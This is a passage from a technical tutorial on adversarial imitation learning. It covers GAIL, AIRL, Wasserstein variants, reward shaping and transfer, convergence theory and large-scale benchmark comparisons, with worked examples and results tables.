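GAIL avoids a full reinforcement learning run for every new reward because neither player solves its problem completely before the other moves, but some of the theory no longer applies. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* describes GAIL's reward player as follow the leader, which responds to the average of all past policies. The 2016 algorithm trains the classifier only on the latest policy's episodes, so earlier policies affect it only through its existing weights. The saddle-point proof also relies on convexity that holds for occupancy measures but not for network weights. Goodfellow and colleagues note the same limitation for GANs, since their convergence proof updates the generated distribution directly, while training a real generator updates its weights, where the objective can have several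 critical points.

### The GAN analogy, part by part

| GAN | GAIL |
|---|---|
| Real sample, such as a photograph | State-action pair from the expert's recordings |
| Generated sample | State-action pair from the learner's episodes |
| Distribution of real data | Expert's occupancy measure |
| Distribution of generated data | Learner's occupancy measure |
| Generator | Policy acting in the environment |
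| Discriminator's probability that a sample is real | 1 − D |
| Generator's loss, the log of the probability that a sample is generated | Cost, log D |

Both columns have the same formula for the best discriminator and the same minimum, −log 4. GAIL also has the same weakness as the original generator loss. When the learner is still poor, a good classifier gives nearly all the learner's pairs a D close to 1, so their rewards are close to zero. For example, a pair with D = 0.99 gets a reward of about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues avoided this problem in GANs by changing the generator's loss, but GAIL keeps the original form.

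The analogy is least exact in the generator's row. A GAN's generator produces a sample by itself, but a policy only picks actions, and the environment supplies the states. As a result, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes, a GAN passes gradients back through the discriminator to the generator, while GAIL gives the policy a reward to maximise.

### Wasserstein critics and other distances

The unpenalised value gap also has a GAN counterpart, the payoff of the Wasserstein GAN introduced earlier. The rewards still need a limit, here on how fast they can change. They must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that a reward's values at two state-action pairs never differ by more than the distance between the pairs. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) places this payoff in a family of measures called integral probability metrics, which differ only in the class of functions used for scoring. The scoring network, called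 the critic, corresponds to the reward player.

Xiao and colleagues proved that the largest gap over 1-Lipschitz rewards equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two occupancy measures. This distance is the smallest average distance that the learner's probability must move to match the expert's. If the bridge and the tunnel are 1 unit apart, the largest gap in the two-route game is |0.7 − p|, as it was with Syed and Schapire's weights.

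The two distances differ more when the learner and expert never do exactly the same thing. Suppose the expert always drives along the centre of the lane and the learner drives a fixed distance to one side. An ideal classifier can separate them perfectly whether the offset is ten centimetres or one metre, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is ten times larger for the one-metre offset, and it shrinks whenever the learner moves closer to the centre. Xiao and colleagues make this argument for Wasserstein rewards, and add that smoother rewards are easier for reinforcement learning to optimise.

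Searching over all 1-Lipschitz functions is intractable, so *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a neural network with a gradient penalty instead. Shani and colleagues' online algorithm is equivalent to this Wasserstein version of GAIL, and *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* reports that it tends to perform about as well as GAIL in practice.

Ho and Ermon prove that the same derivation works for any strictly decreasing convex classification loss. Each loss has its own penalty ψ, and the resulting distance belongs to a family called f-divergences. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) shows that the choice of divergence matters when the learner can't match the expert exactly. In its example, an expert steers around a tree, going left half the time and right the other half, but the learner's policy can only be a bell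 curve around a single steering angle. Minimising either the KL divergence behind behavioural cloning or the Jensen-Shannon divergence behind GAIL tends to make the policy cover both choices, so the learner may aim between them and hit the tree. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence tends to make the policy settle on one side, and in the paper's tests this version imitated such experts more reliably.

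### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and the other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo. The hardest was Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 numbers to observe and 17 to control. Each task had a known reward, which Ho and Ermon used to train an expert with TRPO and to score the learners. The learners received only sampled trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each.

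The experiments compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two methods that solved the same kind of game with narrower reward classes. Feature expectation matching used weighted sums of features with a weight vector of length at most 1, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning used Syed and Schapire's nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Both methods used the same policy network, TRPO steps and amount of interaction as GAIL, so comparing them with GAIL mainly tests the choice of reward player.

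The table converts some of the average scores to a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Task and number of expert trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −4 | 21 | 27 | 101 |
| Hopper, 4 | 1 | 100 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker, 4 | 0 | 54 | 74 | 73 |
| Ant, 4 | 39 | −46 | −132 | 76 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 13 | 53 | 53 | 107 |
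| Humanoid, 240 | 59 | 54 | 53 | 108 |
| Reacher, 4 | 82 | – | – | −61 |

On the MuJoCo tasks other than Reacher, Ho and Ermon report that GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, whatever the number of trajectories. On Humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 60%. GAIL's average was slightly above the expert's, but by less than the standard deviation of the expert's scores. The methods with narrower reward classes did worse than random behaviour on Ant and stayed near 53% on Humanoid, however many demonstrations they had. This fits the argument that a learner can't imitate an expert whose behaviour no reward in the class explains.

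On Reacher, however, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, cloning did about as well as GAIL or better. With four trajectories, cloning came close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. An entropy bonus with λ = 0.001 raised GAIL's average score from −67 to −32, still well below cloning's −11. The two methods were about equal with 11 trajectories, and cloning was ahead again with 18.

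Results on the classic tasks were closer than the paper's main text suggests. The text describes GAIL as always better than the other three methods, but in the detailed scores feature matching also gets a perfect 200 on the pole-balancing task with one, four or seven trajectories. Feature matching is also slightly ahead on the mountain car task for three of the four dataset sizes. The evidence on reliability is thinner for the larger tasks, because only the classic tasks and Reacher have averages over seven policies trained from different random starting weights. One NIPS reviewer wanted to see how much the starting weights mattered and thought the paper glossed over the known difficulty of training GANs.

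GAIL needed few expert demonstrations but a great deal of interaction with the environment. The smallest Humanoid dataset had about 4,000 state-action pairs from the expert, while training used 1,500 rounds of 50,000 pairs from the learner, or 75 million pairs. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that the method is "not particularly sample efficient in terms of environment interaction during training". The amount of interaction was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. To reduce it, they suggested starting from a policy trained by behavioural cloning, which needs no interaction, and they expected that learning a model of the environment would reduce it further.

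## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning: keeping a usable reward

GAIL's classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere at the end of training, so it can't be used to train a second policy, for example on a robot with different legs. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) provides a remedy by building the policy's action probabilities into the discriminator. A GAN's discriminator has to learn both sides of the comparison between real and generated samples, because nobody can compute the probability that the generator produces a particular image. A policy is a set of action probabilities, so the learner's side is already known. The result is a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that works from samples.

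### A discriminator with one half filled in

Let p(τ) be the probability density of a trajectory τ under the expert and q(τ) its density under the learner. The best discriminator outputs p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)). Here D is the probability that the expert produced the sample, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's labels. Finn and colleagues insert the known q and learn only a model of p:

D(τ) = p̃(τ) / (p̃(τ) + q(τ)), where p̃(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / Z

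Here f(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, or minus its cost, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the maximum entropy model for deterministic transitions. D is optimal when p̃ = p, so the best f doesn't depend on the learner's current policy, whereas GAIL's best classifier changes with every policy update.

Z is hard to compute because it sums exp(f) over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning, published by Finn, Levine and Abbeel earlier in 2016, estimates Z by importance sampling, drawing trajectories from a sampling policy q and averaging exp(f(τ)) / q(τ).

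Suppose the bridge has reward 1 and the tunnel 0, so Z = e + 1 = 3.72. A learner that splits its crossings evenly contributes e/0.5 = 5.44 for each bridge crossing and 1/0.5 = 2 for each tunnel crossing, which average 3.72. A learner that takes the bridge on only 1% of days also gives the right average in the long run, but 37% of samples of 100 crossings contain no bridge crossing and give an estimate near 1. The soft-optimal learner takes the bridge on 73% of days, and each of its crossings contributes exactly Z. The best sampling policy is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

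Guided cost learning alternates between improving the reward using the current estimate of Z and training the sampling policy towards soft-optimality. It mixes the demonstrations into the samples in equal parts to avoid missing important trajectories early on.

### The equivalence in three steps

Finn and colleagues show that a GAN with this discriminator does the same thing. Let μ be an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories, and let μ̃ = (p̃ + q)/2 be the model's estimate of the density of μ.

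1. Treat Z as an adjustable number inside the discriminator. The value that minimises the classification loss is Z = E_μ[exp(f(τ)) / μ̃(τ)], which is guided cost learning's estimate.
2. With this Z, a gradient step on the classification loss changes the reward's parameters in the direction E_expert[∂f] − E_μ[(p̃/μ̃) ∂f]. Guided cost learning takes the same step to increase the likelihood of the demonstrations. The first term raises the reward on the expert's trajectories, and the second lowers it on the trajectories that the current reward makes likely.
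3. The policy's loss is E_q[log(1 − D) − log D]. Substituting the formula for D turns this into log Z − J(π, f) − H(π). Z stays fixed during the policy's step, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy.

The loss in the third step adds the two generator losses that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed as alternatives. Only the first, E_q[log(1 − D)], makes the GAN zero-sum. With both terms, the players' losses don't add up to a constant. In the two-route game with the best discriminator, the discriminator's loss plus the learner's is 1.344 + 0.087 = 1.431 when the learner splits its crossings evenly, and 1.386 + 0 = 1.386 when it matches the commuter.

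The game isn't strictly zero-sum when scored as classification. It is much closer to zero-sum when scored by the entropy-regularised value gap, J(expert, f) − J(π, f) − H(π), which is what the policy player minimises. If the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward, D is 1/2 on every trajectory and the discriminator's gradient is half the gradient of the gap, so the reward player moves in the same direction as in the original game.

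The extra term also changes what the policy player minimises. Against a perfect discriminator, its loss is the KL divergence from q to p, whereas GAIL's policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. In Ke and colleagues' steering example, minimising the KL divergence in this direction led the learner to pick one side of the tree. Finn and colleagues expect such a policy to favour realistic behaviour over variety.

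### From trajectories to single steps

Finn and colleagues reported no experiments. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method and found that a discriminator over whole trajectories overfits easily and gives the policy a poor training signal. On a simulated swimmer it scored −10.6, against −11.5 for random behaviour and 141.1 for the expert. Their own method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), classifies single steps instead:

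D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The expected sum of this reward over an episode is J(π, f) + H(π), so the entropy bonus comes from the discriminator's formula.

At the optimum, the learner matches the expert and D = 1/2. D = 1/2 requires exp(f) to equal the expert's action probability, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s). For a soft-optimal expert with α = 1, this logarithm is the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the soft value of the state.

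The table shows the two-route game with the best discriminator for each learner.

| Learner's bridge share | D on bridge | D on tunnel | f on bridge | f on tunnel | Policy's reward on bridge | Policy's reward on tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.375 | −0.357 | −1.204 | 0.336 | −0.511 |
| 0.6 | 0.538 | 0.429 | −0.357 | −1.204 | 0.154 | −0.288 |
| 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.357 | −1.204 | 0 | 0 |
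| 0.8 | 0.467 | 0.600 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.134 | 0.405 |

When the learner matches the commuter, D is 0.5 on both routes and the policy's reward is zero. But f is still log 0.7 on the bridge and log 0.3 on the tunnel. The difference is 0.847, as in the maximum entropy method, and a new learner trained on f with the same entropy bonus recovers the 70/30 split.

In longer episodes, f changes during training. The best single-step discriminator depends on how often the expert and the learner visit each state as well as what they do there, so f also contains the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency to the learner's. This term is zero only when the two frequencies match, so f depends more on the learner in the single-step version than in the trajectory version.

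### Why the advantage is a poor reward to reuse

The function log π_E(a | s) is also the reward that makes behavioural cloning a version of the game. In a new environment, a policy trained on this reward learns to repeat the expert's actions even where they no longer lead to the expert's goals.

The underlying problem is potential shaping, which leaves the maximum entropy method's reward ambiguous too. In the discounted form that Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, it replaces a reward r by

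r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the potential Φ is any function of the state. If the transitions are unknown, these are the only additions guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The advantage is a shaped reward of this kind, with the value function V as its potential.

Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hallway and two rooms. From the hallway, action a leads to room A and action b to room B, and the agent then returns to the hallway. The true reward is 1 in room A and −1 in room B. Setting Φ to 1 in room A, −1 in room B and 0 in the hallway moves the reward from the rooms to the actions, so that a earns 1, b earns −1 and the rooms earn nothing. The best behaviour is the same under both rewards. But if the actions are swapped, so that a leads to room B and b to room A, the agent would switch to b under the true reward, while under the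 shaped reward it would keep choosing a and end up in room B every time.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL's answer is to give the shaping its own term:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator learns g and h together, and after training the designer keeps g and discards h. Because g depends only on the state, it can't reward the choice of door directly, so h has to represent that part of the advantage.

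Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that gives the right policy under all possible transitions must also depend only on the state. The converse requires the training environment to be decomposable, meaning that every pair of states is linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If the training environment is decomposable, a state-only reward that gives an optimal policy there equals the true reward plus a constant, and so works under any transitions. For AIRL, they prove that g is the true reward plus a constant and h is the value function plus a constant, provided that transitions are also deterministic and the discriminator has reached the optimal f.

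The hallway example fails the linking condition because the hallway leads only to rooms and the rooms lead only to the hallway. Adding 1 to the hallway's reward and subtracting 1 from each room's reward doesn't change the best policy there, since the agent must alternate between the hallway and a room. In a building where the agent could stand still, the true reward would keep it in room A, while the altered reward would keep it in the hallway. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put during training can satisfy the condition.

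Restricting the learned reward g(s) to states also excludes some true rewards. For example, a commuter who dislikes sharp braking has a preference about actions, which g(s) can represent only if the state records the braking.

In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) call the linking condition overly restrictive and hard to verify, and propose a different condition for reward transfer. Let P be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the optimal policy, and I the identity matrix. They claim that the reward transfers if and only if the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states. They use random matrix theory to show that this holds with high probability in large environments with random transitions. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, exactly one singular value of P − I was zero and the others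 were near 1.

However, the hallway example is a counterexample. Its matrix has rank 2 with three states, so it passes the test, yet the altered reward above doesn't transfer. The proof averages over actions, so it drops the requirement that determines the reward, namely that the shaping be the same for every action. The random model doesn't settle the question either, because Fu and colleagues' condition already holds there. Almost every state in it can lead to every other in one step, whereas each position in a maze leads only to its neighbours.

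### The 2017 experiments

The first test used random environments with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action in one state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the learned reward could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the true reward.

The main experiments changed the environment after training. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and the opening in the wall moved from the left to the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy on each learned reward in the changed environment, but for GAIL they transferred the policy itself. The table gives mean scores over five runs.

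| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator, states and actions | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Trajectory discriminator, states only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL, states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. On the ant, it was the only learned reward that produced forward movement. The ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, but it scored only 41% of what it did with the true reward. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of shaping, because AIRL's reward term g was a linear function in these tasks, while the trajectory discriminator was a two-layer neural network.

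AIRL and GAIL performed about equally when the environment did not change. With 50 demonstrations, AIRL with a reward based on states and actions scored 1,239 on the ordinary ant and 1,840 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, while GAIL scored 1,359 and 1,643. Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores to 1,089 on the ant and 892 on HalfCheetah, about half its previous HalfCheetah score.

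### Training from scratch on the final reward

In an appendix to the AIRL paper, Fu and colleagues write that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch, because they fit the latest policy's behaviour. The paper's theorems don't cover this problem. Suppose that early in training the learner tries a ferry that the commuter never uses. The reward player lowers the ferry's reward, and the learner stops taking it. From then on no sample includes the ferry, so later updates can accidentally raise its reward again. This doesn't affect the final learner, which no longer takes the ferry, but it can mislead a new learner that tries it. To reduce this effect, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the last 20 rounds of policies.

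In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested retraining directly. They ran a GAIL-style method with state-only rewards on simulated walking robots, kept the final reward and trained a new policy on it in the same environment. The new policy's score was negative on the ant and levelled off well below the expert's on the other three robots. The method had no separate shaping term, so this isn't a test of AIRL itself, but AIRL shares the feature they blame. Both methods follow the primal schedule, so no policy has to learn from the final reward alone, as one would in the dual schedule.

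Their remedy has three main parts. They train the discriminator on all past policies, much as Christiano recommended in his Arbital post. They average the rewards of five discriminators, each trained against a different learner. They also occasionally restart the learner from random weights, less often as training goes on, so the schedule gradually moves from something like the dual one to the primal one.

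| Training procedure | Correlation with true reward, one learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard with restarts | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Standard with all past policies | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Full method without restarts | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Full method | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The restarts made the most difference. A larger reward network didn't help, so capacity was not the problem. Retraining failed, so the low correlation can't be due only to harmless shaping. With the full method, policies trained from scratch did much better, although progress on some robots was slow.

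Learning is also slow because the value gap is the same for a reward and its shaped versions, so nothing pushes the reward player towards one that is easy to learn from. In AIRL, f is the easy reward, because an agent that maximises the advantage only has to look one step ahead. Discarding h makes the reward portable, but the agent must again plan many steps ahead. Sapora and colleagues therefore learn a new shaping term after the reward. In each of 300 generations, they train a policy with each of 64 random variations of the term, then move towards the variations that give the fastest learning. This is only worthwhile if the simulator needs little compute. The resulting rewards trained better policies than behavioural cloning in environments with 5% random actions or altered limb lengths.

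Zhang and colleagues blame the reinforcement learning method instead. They learned AIRL rewards with proximal policy optimisation, which uses only fresh data from the current policy. They then retrained with soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and explores more widely. In three maze transfers and two ant transfers, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. AIRL's reward can therefore be used to train a policy from scratch, at least on these tasks, but the result depends heavily on how the reward is learned and how the new policy is trained.

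### What one environment can reveal

Better training can't recover information that the demonstrations lack. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents AIRL as the remedy for GAIL's dependence on the training environment, but more demonstrations from one environment can't resolve the ambiguity in rewards that may depend on actions. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measure what an environment can reveal by how much the soft-optimal policy changes when the reward changes in a given direction. In the hallway example, the policy is the same under the true reward and the altered one, but in a building where the agent may stand still, the two rewards produce different policies.

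The algorithm chooses which environment the next demonstration should come from. It first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the one where a demonstration would reveal most about the parts still uncertain. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the learner's shortfall in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors. The other comes from directions in feature space that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

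The tests used random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations and was then evaluated on 1,000 unseen environments. The table shows the largest shortfall in value, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. In the first, all the environments differ from each other to a similar degree. In the second, some are much more unusual than others.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
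|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward from one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloned policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Retraining on a reward from a single environment did worse than reusing a cloned policy, contrary to the usual argument that a reward transfers better than a policy. GAIL's reward did worst of all, as the theory predicts. Villin and colleagues didn't test AIRL, and a state-only reward might have done better if the true reward depended only on the state. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert that wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the reachable positions are equally good.

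Gaps in the demonstrations cause a similar problem. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested recovered rewards in a simulated recommendation system modified so that the best policy spent more time in states the demonstrations rarely covered. Two existing methods, IQ-Learn and GenPQR, lost about 17 percentage points of return for every additional 10% of time in such states. A method that learned the rewards of many tasks together showed no significant loss.

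If more environments aren't available, the learner can prepare for several rewards at once. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, show why the reward with the largest margin for the expert may be the wrong one to train on. Their example task is to reach each of two states with probability at least 0.5 within five steps, which requires choosing a certain first action between 50% and 70% of the time. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts all the reward on one of the two states. The optimal policy for this reward always takes the same first action and reaches the other state less than a quarter of the time.

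Zhou and Li keep every reward under which the expert's margin exceeds a threshold. They train a policy to minimise its largest regret over this set, where regret under a reward is the gap between the policy and the best policy for that reward. In the example, this policy succeeds if the threshold is low enough. The method is again a game against a reward player, but the learner competes with the best possible policy instead of the expert. It depends on the set containing a reward that fits the task, and the demonstrations alone aren't enough to check this.

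## Large-scale tests and the limits of the GAN analogy

Adversarial imitation differs most from GANs in having an environment between the policy's output and the sample the classifier receives.

### A generator that acts through an environment

A simulator or a real road usually has no derivative, so the policy player can't follow the classifier's gradient as a GAN's generator does. It has to find out by trial and error how its weights affect the expected reward. The standard estimate is the policy gradient:

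∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · (total reward from step t onwards) ]

This formula needs no derivative of the environment, but its estimates are noisy. In the two-route game, GAIL's first rewards for an even split were 0.875 for the bridge and 0.470 for the tunnel. If the learner's only weight is the log-odds of taking the bridge, a bridge crossing gives a slope estimate of 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.44 and a tunnel crossing gives −0.5 × 0.470 = −0.24. Their average, 0.10, is the true slope, but each estimate misses it by 0.34. Subtracting the average reward of 0.673 before multiplying removes the noise in this case, because both routes then give 0.10. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the learner needs a second network to predict the reward still to come from each state, and the right predictions change whenever the classifier does.

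Another difference is that a GAN draws its noise independently from a fixed distribution, whereas in imitation learning each state depends on the one before, and the distribution of states shifts with every policy update. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (Guan, Xu and Liang, 2020) gives these as two reasons why the usual analysis of min-max training does not carry over. Long episodes also make credit assignment harder. A learner that misses the turning for the bridge spends the rest of the trip on streets the commuter never uses, and the classifier gives all of them rewards near zero, however sensibly the learner drives there. The policy player then has to work out that the low rewards came from one missed turning.

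### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

A constant reward treats all policies alike only if all episodes have the same length. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot task, episode lengths vary because an episode ends when the robot falls over. Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the expert produced a given state-action pair, as in AIRL. GAIL's reward is then −log(1 − D), and an untrained classifier that outputs 0.5 everywhere gives a reward of 0.693 per step. A robot that falls after 50 steps receives a total of about 35, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps receives 693.

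A robot trained by reinforcement learning on this reward learns to stay upright without any demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* reports that, with the classifier fixed at 0.5, the learner scored around 1,000 on Hopper, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavioural cloning achieved. A good result for GAIL on a survival task is therefore weak evidence that the learner has imitated anyone. The alternative reward, log D, is always negative, so it encourages the learner to fall over immediately and avoid further negative rewards. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but early in training the classifier recognises the learner easily, so most rewards are negative and the learner again gains by ending the episode.

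Positive rewards do harm when the task is to finish quickly. In a three-state example from the same paper, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. If the learner goes back to the start once before finishing, the best classifier gives D = 1/2 for the first move, 2/3 for the final move and 0 for the move back, so the rewards are 0.693, 1.099 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78, the detour earns 2.44, and going back and forth between the start and the middle state forever earns 34.8.

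The remedy is to treat "finished" as a state that the agent never leaves and let the classifier assign it a reward. Every episode then has the same length, so a constant reward is neutral again. In the example, with discounted visit counts, the expert's route now earns 70.0, the detour 69.0 and endless looping 20.5. In the paper's test of the remedy, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible. With GAIL's positive reward and no correction, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

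### Troubles that GANs share

Using neural networks as the players causes other difficulties, which GANs share. The minimax theorem doesn't apply to training in practice, because the payoff isn't convex-concave in the network weights. In addition, the guarantee from no-regret play is for the average of all past policies, whereas typical code keeps only the latest one.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* brings the reward player closer to the theory by training the classifier on a replay buffer, which stores state-action pairs from all the policies so far. The reward player therefore responds to roughly the average of those policies. The method omits the weights that would correct the buffer to match the current policy, and it worked well without them. But even if the average matches the expert, the latest policy may not, unless the policy changes in small steps.

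Adversarial imitation also shares with GANs the problem of an overconfident classifier, which leaves a poor learner with almost no reward to follow. Oscillation, which the small game showed exactly, is harder to document at scale. Researchers often call adversarial imitation unstable, but the comparisons below mostly report scores, and a poor score could result from cycling, a weak reinforcement learning method or bad settings. The precautions researchers take are indirect evidence of oscillation. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) trained their adversarial baselines with a gradient penalty, which discourages the classifier's output from changing steeply, a decaying learning rate, and an optimiser designed to damp cycling in games. All three are common in GAN training.

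### What the convergence proofs assume

Without convexity, the weakest proofs show only that gradient steps reach a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer help. Such a point can be bad. In the earlier example of two right turns in a row, the value is p₁p₂, so a driver who never turns right gains nothing from a small chance of turning at just one junction. The gradient is therefore zero at the worst possible policy.

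Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, proved for two-layer networks that the largest value gap over their reward class shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of updates. Their algorithm keeps each network's weights within a fixed distance of random starting values. Guan and colleagues class this setting as a type of linear decision process with very wide networks, though Zhang and colleagues present it as general. Guan and colleagues add that the policy reaches only a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the networks' capacity.

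Guan and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards and any decision process with finitely many states and actions. But they require the payoff to be strongly concave in the reward player's weights, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Their algorithm also runs a series of reward updates before each policy step, as in the primal schedule, whereas GAIL makes only one. Under these conditions the error shrinks as 1/√N for most policy update methods, and roughly as 1/N for TRPO with a regularised policy. Halving the error takes about four times as many samples with regularised TRPO, and eight or sixteen times as many with the other methods.

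A penalty on the reward can make the payoff strongly concave, but it loosens the guarantee on the value gap, which becomes the remaining error plus the largest possible penalty. In the two-route game with the penalty v²/(2η) and v between −1 and 1, this adds 1/(2η), or 0.05 for η = 10. A deep reward network may need a heavy penalty just to make its payoff concave, and the bound is then too loose to be of much use. Theorists are still working on such guarantees, for example in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026).

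### Half a million agents

The proofs give little help with practical settings, such as how large to make the classifier or how fast to train it. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested such settings by varying more than 50 design choices and training over 500,000 agents. They used a single program that covers most of the family, including AIRL and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. Five of the ten tasks involved simulated walking or running robots, and the other five used a simulated five-fingered hand. Three of the hand tasks had demonstrations from a trained agent, and two had demonstrations from people. Each learner received 11 demonstrations, thinned to every twentieth state-action pair.

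Orsini and colleagues drew the settings at random and compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the score to expect from the best of 13 random configurations. This avoids the common problem of a new method looking better because its inventors tuned it more carefully.

Some of the most important choices had little to do with the game. Rescaling the observations often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the task. Algorithms that reuse old experience needed far less interaction than proximal policy optimisation, which mostly discards it. Starting from a cloned policy barely helped, because training with an untrained classifier and value network soon made the policy worse.

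The episode-length correction made a crucial difference wherever length varied. Without it, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks where longer episodes were better. The correction removed this advantage, so much of the apparent imitation had come from the sign of the reward.

A classifier with one hidden layer was enough for the reward player, and it worked best with the largest possible store of past learner data. AIRL's shaping term made little difference to imitation. Adding the policy's log-probability to the classifier made results worse, mainly with an algorithm that reuses old data. However, AIRL includes both the shaping term and the log-probability to obtain a reusable reward, and this study did not test whether the reward could be reused.

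Regularising the classifier mattered only on the harder tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply each layer's output can change, performed best overall. Dropout and weight decay, both standard in supervised learning, did about as well as the gradient penalty borrowed from GANs. Without regularisation, the best learning rate for the classifier was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Updating the reward player slowly seems to have some of the same effect as regularisation, which fits the no-regret theory, although the study did not test that explanation.

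### Why synthetic demonstrations mislead

Most papers in the field train an agent on the true reward and use it as the expert. Orsini and colleagues found that conclusions drawn from these synthetic demonstrations did not carry over to human ones. With synthetic demonstrations, AIRL's reward formula was best, and it helped to give the classifier actions as well as states. With human demonstrations, GAIL's formula was best, leaving out the actions helped, and the classifier had to be smaller, trained more slowly and more heavily regularised.

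People pause to think, so in the same state they may either wait a long time or move decisively. A policy that depends only on the current state reproduces this behavior badly. The people in these recordings also decided when they had finished, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. An exact match may therefore have been impossible.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that this explains the change in the best reward formula. If the learner has to spend a quarter of its time in states no human visited and otherwise matches the human exactly, the KL divergence that AIRL minimises is infinite. GAIL's sum of KL divergences is only 0.19, out of a maximum of 1.39, so GAIL's learner can still improve elsewhere despite the unavoidable mismatch. However, the evidence is thin, because it comes from only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and some of the hammering demonstrations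 may have been failures.

### Reward players that need no training

Two months after that study, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, recommended trying non-adversarial methods first. They gave each method the same tuning budget on four simulated robots and averaged five runs.

| Robot | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | GMMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
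| Ant | 571 | 629 | 421 | 270 | 591 |
| HalfCheetah | 787 | 509 | −863 | 24 | 226 |
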